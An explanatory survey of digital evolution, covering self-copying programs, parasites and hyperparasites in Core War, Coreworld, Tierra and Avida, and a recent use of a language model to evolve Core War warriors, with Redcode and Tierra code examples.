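# Parasites and Replication Strategies in Digital Evolution: Core War, Tierra, Avida and Later Systems

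## Programs that copy themselves and what evolution needs

Digital evolution is the study of computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, inside a simulated computer with limited memory and processor time. Programs that copy themselves well become common while the others disappear, and over many generations the code changes in ways nobody planned. Biologists and computer scientists use these systems because they can watch thousands of generations and record every step.

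The best-known result in the field comes from Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built at the University of Delaware. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991) reports that he started Tierra with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which could only copy itself. Within the first few million executed instructions, a 45-instruction program appeared that Ray had not written. It lacked the ancestor's copying code and reproduced only by running that code in a neighbouring program.

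### How a program copies itself

A computer's memory is a long row of cells, each with a number called its address. Each cell holds a small number, which can be a piece of data or stand for a machine instruction. Machine instructions are the elementary operations that the processor can carry out, such as adding one to a number, copying the contents of one cell into another, or jumping to a different place in the program. Every program, whatever language its author used, runs as a list of machine instructions.

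The processor keeps the address of the next instruction in an instruction pointer. It fetches the instruction at that address, decodes it, carries it out, moves the pointer forward one cell and starts again. A jump instruction breaks the sequence by putting a new address into the pointer. The processor also has a few registers, which hold the numbers it is working on.

No step of this cycle checks which program's code the pointer is in, so if one program's pointer lands inside another program, the processor continues from there unless the system's designer has added a rule against it. Because a program is a row of numbers in memory, an instruction can read and copy it like any other data, even when the instruction is part of that program.

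Processor time is the number of instructions a program gets to execute. Tierra gives each program its own simulated processor, but one real machine does the work of all of them, so the programs take turns executing a small slice of instructions. Ray compared processor time to the energy that living things take from the sun, and memory to the space they live in.

A self-replicator is a program that, when run, produces a working copy of itself. Suppose that Ray's ancestor occupies cells 1,000 to 1,079 of the shared memory, which he called the soup. It first finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and calculates its size from their addresses. Then it requests a free block of the same size, say from cell 5,000 onwards, and calls its copy procedure. This is a short loop that uses three registers to hold the address to read from (1,000), the address to write to (5,000) and the number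 of instructions left to copy (80). The loop copies the contents of cell 1,000 into cell 5,000, lowers the count by one, raises both addresses by one and jumps back to its start. When the count reaches zero, the new block contains the same 80 instructions. A final instruction gives that block its own instruction pointer, so that both programs now run. The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one, because it measures itself only once. This is roughly ten instructions executed for each one copied.

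The copy must also work in its new location. Ordinary machine code refers to memory cells by their exact addresses, so a copy that has moved still points to the old location. According to Bell Labs' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971), a letter by the three programmers behind an early game of self-copying programs, a player therefore could not simply copy an individual's code. V. A. Vyssotsky, who invented the game, wrote a five-instruction loop that copied the code and corrected its addresses, and it "instantly became standard". Tierra's programs avoid the problem by searching for patterns in memory instead of using addresses.

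### Three conditions for evolution

A program that makes perfect copies of itself forever does not evolve. In their introduction to Avida, a later system similar to Tierra, Ofria and Wilke start from three conditions that the philosopher Daniel Dennett laid down: replication, variation and differential fitness. Individuals in a population must reproduce; they must differ from one another and pass at least some of the differences on to their offspring; and some variants must leave more descendants than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the most influential version of these conditions in 1970, and philosophers have argued over the wording ever since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* recounts. The conditions don't require cells, DNA or chemistry, so a population of programs can meet them.

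In Tierra, the ancestor program contains the code that copies it. The system deliberately introduces variation by flipping a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3 and 8 per cent of the copies of an 80-instruction program contain an error. It also flips bits anywhere in the soup, about once in every 10,000 instructions executed. Inheritance needs no extra mechanism, because the copy procedure reads whatever is in memory. A program with an altered instruction therefore passes the alteration on, provided that it can still copy itself.

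Programs succeed unequally because memory and processor time are limited. Most of Ray's runs used a soup of 60,000 cells, enough for 750 programs of the ancestor's size. A population that starts with one program and doubles at every round of copying would run out of space within ten rounds. Charles Darwin made the same argument about elephants, which breed slowly but would still overrun any territory if nothing checked them. When Tierra's memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine that Ray named the reaper begins to remove programs. It generally removes the oldest first, but a program whose instructions keep failing goes sooner. Competition between programs means only that a memory cell or slice of processor time used by one is unavailable to the others. If a variant finishes its copies sooner than the rest, or survives longer, its descendants take up a growing share of the space.

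Many textbook statements measure success by the number of offspring an individual leaves, which is a poor measure for programs. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), describes a population of two types in which every individual splits into two, but type A splits sooner than type B. If A splits every day and B every second day, a population that starts with one of each has 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B after ten days. This is natural selection, even though individuals of both types have the same number of offspring. The rate of increase is a better measure, and short programs have an advantage there because they have fewer instructions to copy.

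*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) shows how little else selection requires. Each program trained a small neural network to reproduce the program's own text, then wrote out the result and ran it. Every program left two offspring with slightly altered settings, such as the size of the network and how fast it learned. At most 16 programs could run at once, and a supervising routine shut down the oldest when a new one would exceed that limit. Over the course of 500 programs, the average time to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41, although nobody had scored the programs on speed. Only a handful of numbers could change, so the programs became faster at the same task but could not have turned into anything else.

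The Bell Labs game lacked most of the variation that evolution needs. Its programs copied themselves and some did far better than others, but they barely varied within a game. The important changes came from the players, who studied one another's code after each game and rewrote their own. The only partial exception was the program with which Robert Morris ended the contest. Each copy probed its enemies at a certain distance from their edge, changed the distance when a probe failed, and passed a successful distance on to its offspring. This single heritable number was enough to make the program unbeatable under the rules of the day.

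Meeting all three conditions does not guarantee interesting results. A population can meet them and settle into a balance in which nothing further changes. The code may also be brittle, so that almost any random change produces a program that does not work. Ray thought real machine code was normally brittle, and that computer viruses and the programs of Core War, a 1980s successor to the Bell Labs game, could copy themselves but were unlikely ever to evolve.

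### Implicit fitness and imposed reward

In biology, fitness is success in leaving descendants. Fitness can arise in a digital system in two ways, and much of the argument about what these systems prove depends on which one the experimenters used.

Implicit fitness is reproductive success that depends only on how well a program copies itself among the others. In Tierra, Ray neither scored programs nor listed behaviours to look for; a program did well if its copies became numerous. He argued that this freedom was essential because selection by criteria the experimenter sets in advance "can never be as creative as natural selection", whereas programs left to themselves find ways of using one another that no designer would have thought of. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) likewise relied on competition for space and execution time, with no score.

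An imposed reward is an advantage that the experimenter grants for a chosen task. Avida is the standard example. Adami's *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* describes how it allocates processor time. Each program gets a basic amount in proportion to its length, so that long programs are not at a disadvantage. It gets a bonus if it reads numbers from its surroundings, performs a logical operation on them and writes out the result. There are 78 operations with up to three inputs that can earn a bonus, and a program must build them all from NAND ("not both"), the only elementary logical operation in the language. Starting from an ancestor of 20 instructions that could only copy itself, such runs readily produced programs several hundred instructions long that performed a good part of the 78 operations.

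Explicit and implicit fitness can operate together. An Avida program that earns a bonus must still copy itself, and it loses its place if others do so faster. The experimenter can also influence implicit fitness. In Tierra, Ray could set how a program's time slice depended on its size. If the slice grew in proportion to size, a program of 160 instructions got twice the time of one with 80 but had about twice as much to copy, so neither gained an advantage. If every program got the same slice, the shorter one finished first, so selection favoured small size. Ray set no reward for parasites, but some of his settings favoured short programs, such as parasites.

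Godfrey-Smith holds that the contrast between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. As a matter of definition he has a good case, because a bonus for arithmetic is one more feature of the environment, and programs adapt to it by the same process. But the contrast does matter for what an experiment can prove. Adami warns that in artificial life "you often get what you select for". If an experimenter rewards programs for performing logic and they come to perform it, the run may show a great deal about how complex code arises, but the experimenter chose the goal. A parasite that appears without any reward for parasitism is better evidence that copying under scarcity can produce parasites by itself.

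### Parasites, hosts and hyperparasites

A digital organism is a self-replicating program treated as an individual in an evolving population. The names for relations between digital organisms come from biology. A parasite cannot copy itself alone, so it uses the code or processor time of another program, called its host. A hyperparasite can copy itself alone and also captures the processor time of parasites that use its code.

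An experimenter can test these definitions. Ray put a program into an otherwise empty soup to see whether it could reproduce, then put it in with others. The ancestor reproduces alone. The 45-instruction program does not, but it multiplies when the ancestor is present.

The word "parasite" covers both programs that use another program's code and programs that take its processor time. Tierra's 45-instruction parasite takes no processor time from its host. It runs the host's copy procedure on its own processor, so the host loses only through competition for space. A hyperparasite takes processor time from parasites. When a parasite's instruction pointer enters the hyperparasite's code, the pointer does not return, and the parasite's processor then makes copies of the hyperparasite.

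Words such as "exploit", "steal" and "cheat" appear throughout this literature. Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that his programs "kept coming up with ways to exploit each other". For now, such words describe what code does. "A steals processor time from B" means that B's instruction pointer is running instructions that write copies of A, and "A resists B" means that B's calls to A's code fail. Neither statement implies that a program wants anything or represents its neighbour. Whether the strategies still have a purpose in some weaker sense is a separate question.

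### A short chronology

- 1950s: Nils Aall Barricelli, working at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, ran populations of numbers that copied themselves along a row of cells, experiments that Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, have since replicated.
- 1961: Vyssotsky, M. D. McIlroy and Morris played Darwin at Bell Labs, on an IBM 7090.
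- 1984: A. K. Dewdney presented an updated version of the game, Core War, in *Scientific American*.
- 1991: Ray published his account of Tierra and its parasites.
- 1993: A group at Caltech created Avida, with Tierra as its model.
- 1990s to 2026: Several researchers dropped the hand-written ancestor and looked for self-replicators in random code. John Koza found them among random programs in the language Lisp, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes, and Andrew Pargellis saw them arise in his Amoeba system in 1996. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues obtained them in 2024 from random strings that ran and rewrote one another, and in July 2026 Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, reported that well-chosen random sampling finds them faster still.

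## Core War: copying, bombing and capture in an unprotected memory

Core War is a programming game in which two or more programs share the memory of a simulated computer, and a program wins by making the others crash. A. K. Dewdney and his student David Jones built it at the University of Western Ontario, and Dewdney introduced it to the public in 1984. He got the idea from a story about Creeper, a program that copied itself through a company's network until someone wrote a second program, Reaper, to destroy the copies. When Dewdney traced the story, it seemed to be a mixture of two real programs: a Bell Labs game and Worm, a Xerox program that spread over idle machines to run large jobs on them.

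Core War players wrote by hand several of the tricks that later evolved in Tierra. The game also supplied the language for one of the first attempts to evolve self-copying machine code.

### The rules

The shared memory, called the core, is a ring of typically 8,000 cells, so the last cell is next to the first. Each cell holds one instruction in Redcode, a simplified machine language. An instruction has an operation and two number fields, A and B. The simulator places the programs, called warriors, at random positions and then executes one instruction from each in turn. Every instruction takes one turn.

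A program dies when it executes a DAT, an instruction that only stores data. If the programs are still running when time is up, the game is a draw.

Addresses in Redcode are relative to the instruction that contains them, so 0 means the instruction's own cell, 1 the next cell and -1 the previous one. A program cannot determine its absolute position in the core and doesn't need to. A copy therefore works wherever it lands, without the address corrections that the Bell Labs players had to make.

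Any instruction may read, overwrite or jump to any cell, including the opponent's. The simplest attack is therefore to copy a DAT into the opponent's code and wait for the opponent to execute it. Tierra later stopped programs from writing into one another's cells.

### Two short programs: the Imp and the Dwarf

The shortest Core War program is a single instruction, which Dewdney named the Imp:

```
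MOV 0, 1
```

The Imp is a single MOV instruction, which copies the contents of one cell into another. It copies itself into the next cell, and the instruction pointer then moves forward one cell and executes the copy. The Imp travels round the core in this way, one cell per turn, leaving a trail of identical instructions.

The Dwarf stays where it is and drops a DAT into every fourth cell. A beginners' guide by Ilmari Karonen gives it in modern notation. If it happens to occupy cells 100 to 103, it looks like this:

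```
100   ADD #4, 3      add 4 to the B field of cell 103
101   MOV 2, @2      copy cell 103 to the cell its B field points to
102   JMP -2         go back to cell 100
103   DAT #0, #0     the bomb, which also records the next target
```

The # sign marks a plain number, and the @ sign marks an address that the processor looks up in another cell. On the first turn, the ADD changes the B field of cell 103 from 0 to 4. On the second turn, the MOV reads that 4 and copies the DAT four cells past cell 103, into cell 107. On the third turn, the program jumps back to the start. The next bombs land in cells 111, 115 and so on around the ring.

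After 6,000 turns the Dwarf's bombing has gone all the way round the core and reaches cell 103, which already holds a DAT, so the bomb does no damage. The bombs miss the Dwarf's own code because the core's size, 8,000 cells, is divisible by four. In a core of 8,001 cells they would eventually hit it.

A program that bombs every fourth cell hits any stationary program of four or more cells within one pass through memory. Dewdney's original Dwarf bombed every fifth cell. When two of these Dwarfs play each other, each wins 30 per cent of the games, and in the other 40 per cent neither lands a fatal hit.

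If the Imp reaches the Dwarf, it overwrites the Dwarf's instructions with MOV 0, 1. The Dwarf's next jump then most likely lands on one of these copies, and the Dwarf's instruction pointer runs Imp code from then on. Two Imps now circle the core, and the game is a draw. The Dwarf's processor is copying the Imp, although the Imp was not designed to make this happen.

### Programs that copy themselves

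A program can escape bombs by moving. Dewdney's Gemini copies itself 100 cells ahead and then jumps to the copy. Its copying loop works like that of Ray's ancestor, but it keeps the read and write addresses in two data cells at the start of the program. The loop changes the second data cell before copying it, so Gemini has to reset that cell in the copy before jumping there. Only one copy runs at a time, and the old ones stay behind as dead code.

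Players soon added SPL ("split"), an instruction that lets all the copies run. It starts a second process, with its own instruction pointer, at another address, while the first process carries on with the next instruction. A program's processes take its turns in rotation, so if there are three, each runs on every third turn. Extra processes don't make the program run faster, but they make it harder to kill, because it loses only when every process has executed a DAT.

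MICE, written by Chip Wendell, won the first Core War tournament, which Dewdney covered in his column *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory*. Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) print an eight-cell version in *Core-Evolution*. The first cell is a counter, which the program sets to 7. The program then copies its instructions one at a time to cells about 700 places away, working back from the last to the second and lowering the counter each time. Next, an SPL starts a process in the copy, and the original adds 417 to the destination address and begins again. If something has meanwhile written a number into the counter, the jump back to the start fails and the process runs into a DAT, which stops it.

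One round copies seven instructions in 18 turns, or about two and a half turns per instruction. Tierra's ancestor needs about ten. Redcode is quicker because a single MOV can both copy a whole instruction and move the write address.

### Why no strategy beats all the others

Players sort warriors into types and name the three commonest after the children's game of paper, scissors and stone. *Strategy*, a page on a players' website, describes how they usually fare against one another:

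| Type | How it works | Usually beats | Usually loses to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone (bomber) | drops DATs blindly through the core | scissors | paper |
| Paper (replicator) | makes many copies of itself and runs them all | stone | scissors |
| Scissors (scanner) | searches for the opponent's code and attacks where it finds some | paper | stone |
| Vampire | plants jumps that divert the opponent's processes | scissors | stone |

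Stones (bombers) beat scissors (scanners) largely because a scanner needs more code, which makes it a bigger target. *My First Corewar Book* concludes that "frenzied maniacs can often kill the slow brooding kind." Paper beats stone because it makes copies faster than a bomber can hit them, but this became less reliable after W. Mintardjo gave one of his stones a final phase that wipes the whole core twice.

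Scissors are the hardest strategy to make work because no attacker can destroy copies as fast as a replicator makes them. According to corewar.info, the solution is to attack in two stages. The scanner first writes SPL instructions into the replicator's code. When the replicator's processes execute them, they create useless extra processes that take up some of the program's turns and slow its copying. Only then does the scanner write DATs. Modern replicators already spend nearly half their time splitting, so the scanner has to plant several SPLs in a row to make much difference.

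Vampires do something closer to what later evolved in Tierra. A vampire scatters JMP instructions through the core, all pointing to a trap inside its own code. When one of the opponent's processes reaches such a JMP, it jumps into the trap. In one early design the trap is:

```
trap   SPL 1, -100
       MOV bomb, <-1
       JMP trap
bomb   DAT #0
```

The SPL starts another process in the next cell, and the captured process moves on to that cell too, so the number of processes in the trap grows on every pass. Each process copies a DAT into the core and jumps back. The < sign moves the target back one cell every time, starting about 100 cells before the trap. The wipe runs backwards round the ring and reaches the trap before it reaches the vampire's main loop, which sits just before the trap. The captured processes then execute a DAT and die.

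The simulator gives each program its turns regardless of whose code its processes are executing. Once a vampire has captured some of the opponent's processes, the opponent uses its own turns to wipe the core with DATs for the vampire. Tierra's hyperparasites capture processor time in the same way, but they use it to copy themselves.

People wrote all of these programs, including the vampires, usually with particular opponents in mind. *Listing by types of components*, an archive of warriors, files each warrior under every technique it uses, because most combine several. According to *Strategy*, some of the most successful warriors ever pair a stone with Imps, which are hard to kill and turn losses into draws. Some warriors detect when their opponent is a copy of themselves, and one of the two then kills itself so that the other wins. The players invented these refinements between games, as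 the Bell Labs players had done.

### Coreworld: letting Redcode evolve

The obvious next experiment was to introduce copying errors and let the programs run without intervention. Rasmussen and his colleagues did this at the Technical University of Denmark and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Their simulator, VENUS, became known as Coreworld, from the title of their 1990 journal article.

VENUS had a ring of 3,584 cells and executed up to 220 processes at each update. Whenever a MOV copied an instruction, there was a fixed chance that it would instead write a random one of the ten Redcode instructions, with random numbers in its fields. The simulator also started new processes at random places, so that activity in the core could never die out. Each cell held a small stock of computing resource, and an instruction could run only if the cells around it together held enough for one execution.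 Each cell regained enough for a tenth of an execution per update in "desert" settings, and enough for half an execution in "jungle" settings.

Every human-designed program died out, including the researchers' own and those written for tournaments. MICE, which the researchers used to start many of the runs, could not copy itself once an error had changed any of its instructions or a stray process had entered its code. Its copies went wrong one after another, and some decayed into short loops that copied a single instruction repeatedly. These loops filled long stretches of the core with identical cells before they broke down too.

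In some jungle runs, a new kind of structure then took over. After about 100,000 updates, one core contained two large structures made mostly of MOV and SPL instructions. There were more than 800 of each instruction, and together they filled over a third of the memory. The MOVs mostly copied other MOVs and SPLs, and the SPLs kept starting processes on more of the same. Errors did little harm because the mixture had no particular order. Rasmussen and colleagues note that this structure expands and mixes with whatever it meets, rather than making a true copy of itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, by contrast, count two-instruction MOV-SPL programs in Coreworld as simple self-replicators that often take over.

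Rasmussen's group wanted a way to say that this outcome was more interesting than an Imp, and they proposed a rough measure:

complexity = N × (D − 1) × B

N is the number of instructions that interact, D is the number of different kinds among them, and B is the share of random changes that leave the structure working. A population of Imps scores zero because it contains only one kind of instruction. MICE scores almost zero because nearly every change destroys it. The MOV-SPL mixture can score high because none of the three factors is zero. It may involve many interacting instructions, it contains more than one kind, and it withstands errors well. The group devised the measure after seeing the results, so a high score for the mixture is not independent evidence. But B does measure brittleness, which turned out to be the main obstacle.

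Other runs ended with about four-fifths of the core filled with a single comparison instruction, or with 1,323 copies of ADD and hardly any activity. The runs with the richest histories passed through four stages and then stopped changing. The researchers did not claim open-ended evolution. They blamed Redcode's brittleness and small instruction set, and remarked that programs in a one-dimensional world could not get past each other without changing each other.

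Later writers explain the failure in two other ways. Adami says the programs inevitably overwrote their neighbours while copying themselves, so populations died very quickly. *Taking the redpill* (2011), which evolves real machine code, attributes the failure to the number fields, because a random change to an operation and a random change to its numbers are unlikely to fit together. In an otherwise empty core, for example, the Imp (MOV 0, 1) survives with only one of the 8,000 possible values of its second number. If an error changes it to MOV 0, 2, the copy lands two cells ahead, and the program dies when the instruction pointer reaches the empty cell in between.

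These explanations are compatible, because a program that cannot survive one altered instruction will die whether the cause is a copying error or a neighbour's stray write. Adami's summary, however, leaves out the MOV-SPL structures, which lasted because they were so disorderly. Ray dealt with both problems in Tierra by protecting each program's memory and giving his instructions no numeric fields.

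### Breeding warriors

Other researchers kept the game and used genetic programming to evolve better players for it. In genetic programming, a computer scores a population of programs, keeps the best and produces new ones by changing or recombining them at random. John Perry wrote about this approach to Core War as early as 1991. Fulvio Corno and colleagues later produced some of the best warriors for "nano" Core War, a version with a very small core. Most of these methods did not scale to a full-size core, where random changes almost always ruin a program.

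In January 2026 Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and the company Sakana AI replaced the random changes with a language model in *Digital Red Queen*. They named their method after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Biologists use the name for evolution in which a species must keep adapting to hold its own against others that are adapting too.

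The method starts with one warrior and, in the first round, searches for a second that beats it. Earlier warriors never change, and each later round searches for a new one that does well in a battle against all of them at once.

Within a round, the search keeps a grid of warriors sorted by how many processes they start and how much of the core they touch. Each square holds only the best warrior of its kind found so far. The program picks a warrior from the grid at random and prompts GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI language model, to try to improve it. It then runs the result in battle and puts it into the appropriate square if it beats the warrior there. The grid preserves odd designs that are weak now but may lead to better ones. Replacing the grid with a single square made the search clearly worse, especially in later rounds.

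The score rewards a warrior both for surviving and for outlasting the others:

```
Fitness(i) = sum over t = 1 ... T of  (N / T) × A(i,t) / [A(1,t) + ... + A(N,t)]
```

N is the number of warriors, T is the length of the battle in steps, and A(i,t) is 1 if warrior i is alive at step t and 0 otherwise. At every step the living warriors share N/T points equally. If two warriors fight for 80,000 steps, the length used in the experiments, and one kills the other exactly halfway, each has earned 0.5 by then. The survivor earns another 1.0 in the second half and finishes with 1.5 against 0.5. In a draw each gets 1. Each score in the experiments is an average over 20 battles with random starting positions.

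The first experiment ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 warriors written by people, with 1,000 attempts at improvement per opponent. A warrior that the language model wrote without any evolution beat 1.7 per cent of the human ones on average. Choosing the best of eight attempts produced a set that together beat 22.1 per cent. The evolved set beat 89.1 per cent and beat or tied 96.3 per cent, or 283 of the 294. These figures count a human warrior as beaten if at least one warrior in the set beats it, and the evolved set included a warrior evolved specifically against each human one. A single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9 per cent of the human warriors on average. The comparison also favours evolution, which had 1,000 attempts per opponent, while the sampling method had far fewer. Still, the result shows that selection can produce effective specialists from a model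 whose unevolved warriors rarely win.

The experiment with many rounds examines what happens when the opponents keep changing. Kumar and colleagues started 96 separate runs from 96 different human warriors and tested the resulting warriors against 317 human warriors not used in the search. Over the rounds, the average warrior beat or tied more and more of this test set, and one of the best beat 80 per cent of it.

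The 96 runs also became more alike in behaviour, even though their starting warriors differed. The researchers described each warrior by its scores against the human-written opponents, and these scores grew more similar across the runs. The code did not converge. The researchers used a second model to turn each warrior's code into a list of numbers, and the spread of those numbers stayed the same. They compare this with the eyes of insects and mammals, which evolved separately to do the same job by different means.

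The convergence is weak. It appears only in statistics across many runs, and the fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Selection may also not be the only cause. All 96 runs used the same language model with the same instructions, so the model's habits could make the runs converge, although one might then expect the code to become more alike too.

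Having to beat every predecessor also reduced the circularity familiar from human play, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The researchers found 77 per cent fewer of these three-warrior cycles when each new warrior faced the previous ten instead of only the most recent one. A new warrior that can no longer beat an old opponent gets a lower score, so it can't win simply by going back to an earlier strategy.

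The warriors that did best started many processes and touched little of the core. Among warriors that started few processes, those that covered a lot of memory did better. One warrior combined copying itself with bombing.

The language model's instructions included a Redcode manual and several classic human programs, so bombing and copying were available from the start. This use of Core War tests how well a search can combine and improve known strategies, but it cannot show whether those strategies would arise without an author.

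The warriors also don't evolve in the way Tierra's programs do. The score is an imposed reward, and an outside program decides which warriors to keep. Earlier warriors are frozen, so they don't adapt to newcomers. The group suggests, as a possible extension, a population of warriors that all adapt to one another. Most importantly, a warrior can leave descendants without copying a single instruction, because the language model writes its successors.

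## How Tierra works: shared code, protected memory and limited time

Tierra (Spanish for "Earth") has a small operating system that only sets which cells a program may write to, how long it runs at each turn and when it loses its memory. No outside program picks winners. Ray used a simulated machine partly for safety and partly because he wanted a machine language that could survive random changes.

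### Open reading, closed writing

Every program in the 60,000-cell soup has its own block of cells, where no other program can write. A program can obtain one extra block at a time by executing MAL (memory allocation), so it can work on only one copy at a time. It builds the copy in that block and, when the copy is complete, executes DIVIDE. The copy then gets its own instruction pointer, and the original program loses the right to write in the new block. Both programs can now request another block.

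Reading and executing have no such limits. Ray compared the arrangement to a semi-permeable membrane around a cell. The manual for a later version, *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (Ray, 1998), includes a snapshot of the 45-instruction parasite running a neighbour's code, with its instruction pointer 23 memory cells before the start of its own block.

When a program dies, the system frees its block but leaves the instructions in place. Other programs can still read and execute the dead code until something overwrites it.

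### Turns, deaths and errors

Each program's processor has four registers. The ax and bx registers hold addresses, and cx and dx hold numbers. The processor also has a flag that records errors and a stack that stores up to ten numbers and returns the most recent one first.

The slicer, the routine that gives each program its turn, keeps the programs in a circular queue. A newborn program joins just ahead of its parent, so almost every other program gets a turn before it does.

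The reaper uses a second queue. New programs join at the bottom, and the reaper removes programs from the top. Each time a program makes an error, it moves up one place, unless the program above it has made more errors. Two instructions are hard to execute without an error, so a program that executes either one successfully moves down one place, unless it has made more errors than the program below it.

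Random changes come from copying errors, background flips and processor errors. Background flips eventually break every program. The processor occasionally carries out an instruction wrongly, for example by adding two or nothing to a register instead of one. In a sample run in the manual, such errors occurred about once in 40,000 instructions.

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a longer account of the same system, Ray varied the rates of all three kinds of change together in eight steps. When a mutation hit every program, or every second program, in each generation, the populations were unstable and often died out. Programs became shorter and faster most quickly at one mutation per four generations. The greatest variety of program sizes coexisted at one per eight or sixteen generations, and many of those sizes belonged to parasites.

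### A language without addresses

Tierra's language has 32 instructions, one for each possible pattern of five bits. A flipped bit therefore always turns one valid instruction into another, though the resulting program may still fail.

The version of Redcode that Ray discussed had only ten operations, fewer than Tierra. But most of them take two number fields, each combining one of four ways of reading an address with an integer. Because an error can change any part of an instruction, Ray counted every combination as a separate instruction and arrived at about 10^11. The figure depends on the range of integers. With the 8,000 values of a standard core, the same calculation gives 10 × (4 × 8,000)², or about 10^10, which is still about 300 million times as many as Tierra has.

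The difference affects how many of the possible small changes to a working program evolution can try. Each of the ancestor's 80 instructions has five bits, so only 400 programs differ from it by one flipped bit. A full soup produces about 900 births per million instructions executed, and between 3 and 8 per cent of the copies contain an error, so 400 faulty copies appear within roughly 6 to 15 million instructions. Many would repeat the same change, but a large share of the possible changes is tried at least once.

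Ray removed the number fields from instructions to keep the instruction set this small. Instructions work only on the registers and the stack, so a program that needs a number has to build it. The ancestor makes the number 4 by setting cx to zero, flipping its lowest bit to get 1, and shifting the bits left twice to get 2 and then 4.

Programs in Tierra refer to places in memory by patterns of instructions instead of numeric addresses. Two of the 32 instructions, NOP-0 and NOP-1, do nothing when executed, and a row of them forms a template. A jump instruction followed by a template sends the instruction pointer to the nearest complementary template, which has NOP-1 wherever the first has NOP-0, and vice versa. Ray took the idea from proteins, which find each other in a cell because their surfaces fit together, without using coordinates.

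Suppose that the ancestor again occupies cells 1,000 to 1,079. This is how it calls its copy procedure:

```
1,028   CALL
1,029   NOP-0
1,030   NOP-0
1,031   NOP-1
1,032   NOP-1
1,033   DIVIDE
...
1,040   NOP-1
1,041   NOP-1
1,042   NOP-0
1,043   NOP-0
1,044   PUSH ax     (the copy procedure starts work here)
```

The processor reads the template after CALL, which is 0011, works out its complement, 1100, and searches outwards from the CALL in both directions. The templates behind the CALL have other patterns, such as 1101 and 1111, so the nearest match starts 12 cells ahead, in cell 1,040. The instruction pointer moves to the end of that template and continues from cell 1,044. CALL also stores a return address on the stack, so when the copy procedure finishes with RET (return), the pointer goes back to the main program, where the next working instruction is DIVIDE.

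Ray generally limited the search to 200 to 400 instructions. If there is no match within that distance, the processor sets the error flag and ignores the instruction, and the program moves up the reaper's queue. The search can extend past the edge of the program's own block. The 45-instruction parasite has the same CALL and template as the ancestor but no copy procedure, so its search continues into neighbouring programs.

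A flipped bit in a template can redirect a program without otherwise damaging it. Of the five possible bit flips in a NOP, one turns it into the other kind of NOP, and four turn it into a working instruction, which breaks the template. In an example from MacTierra, a re-implementation of Tierra, a 0001 template becomes 0011, and the jump still works but goes to a different place.

In the manual, Ray calls the original computer "very poorly designed, except with respect to the features that make it evolvable". It had no input or output, for instance, and no way to move data between the registers and the soup. He also could not tell which features evolution needed, because his first language worked at the first attempt and he had nothing to compare it with.

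### The ancestor, part by part

Ray wrote the ancestor to test the simulator while he was still debugging it. Counting its cells from 0, it has these parts:

| Cells | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | template 1111, which marks the beginning |
| 4–8 | builds the number 4, the length of a template |
| 9–22 | finds the beginning and the end, and calculates the size |
| 23–26 | template 1101, which marks the start of the reproduction loop |
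| 27–33 | requests memory, calls the copy procedure, divides |
| 34–38 | jumps back to the reproduction loop |
| 40–46 | template 1100, then saves three registers on the stack |
| 47–65 | copies one instruction at a time |
| 67–74 | template 1011, then restores the registers and returns |
| 75–78 | template 1110, which marks the end |

Cells 39, 66 and 79 each contain an instruction that only keeps neighbouring templates apart. Without cell 39, the template of the jump before it would run into the one that marks the copy procedure. Cell 79 separates the template at the end of one program from the one at the beginning of the next. The ancestor has twelve templates of four cells each, so 48 of its 80 instructions are there to mark places.

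To measure itself, the ancestor first searches backwards for the template 1111. The search returns the address just after the template, 1,004, and the program subtracts 4 to get its starting address, 1,000. It uses the number 4 only for this. Next it searches forwards for 1110 and gets 1,079. It adds 1 to include the spare instruction in the last cell, then subtracts 1,000 to get its length, 80, which it stores in cx.

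MAL then puts the address of the new block, say 5,000, into ax. The copy procedure stores the three values 5,000, 1,000 and 80 on the stack, because the copying loop is about to change them.

One pass of the loop takes ten instructions, four of which are the NOPs in the exit jump's template. The processor skips the jump until the copying is finished, but it still executes the template. Seventy-nine full passes and a last pass of four instructions make 794, nearly all of the instructions needed to make a copy. When cx reaches zero, the procedure restores the three original values from the stack and returns.

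After dividing, the ancestor still has its own address and size in its registers, so it jumps back to the reproduction loop. It executes this one jump instead of the 27 instructions in cells 0 to 26, so each later copy takes 813 instructions, compared with 839 for the first.

After about 400,000 instructions, Ray's soup had grown from one ancestor to the level at which the reaper starts. It then held about 375 complete programs, which took up half of the memory, along with their unfinished copies. Ray did much of the development on a Toshiba laptop that ran 12 million Tierra instructions an hour, so filling the soup took about two minutes.

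In the manual's sample run, the population then levels off. The first million instructions brought 988 births and 612 deaths, leaving 377 adults, 202 of which still had the ancestor's exact code. The second million brought 880 births and 881 deaths. When the soup has just filled up, most programs reproduce only once before the reaper removes them, so copying even slightly faster makes a difference.

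### The size setting

Whether a short program does save time depends on how the slicer calculates the length of a slice. It raises the program's size to a power that the experimenter chooses, which Ray (1995), in *Time Sharing*, calls the slicer power. With k as a constant and p as the power:

```
instructions per slice  =  k × size^p
slices needed per copy  ≈  10 × size / (k × size^p)
                        =  (10 / k) × size^(1 − p)
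```

The 10 is the cost of copying one instruction with the ancestor's loop. Here is the number of slices that programs of three sizes need for one copy, with the ancestor's number as 1:

| Power | 45 instructions | 80 instructions | 400 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every slice the same) | 0.56 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 (slice in proportion to size) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
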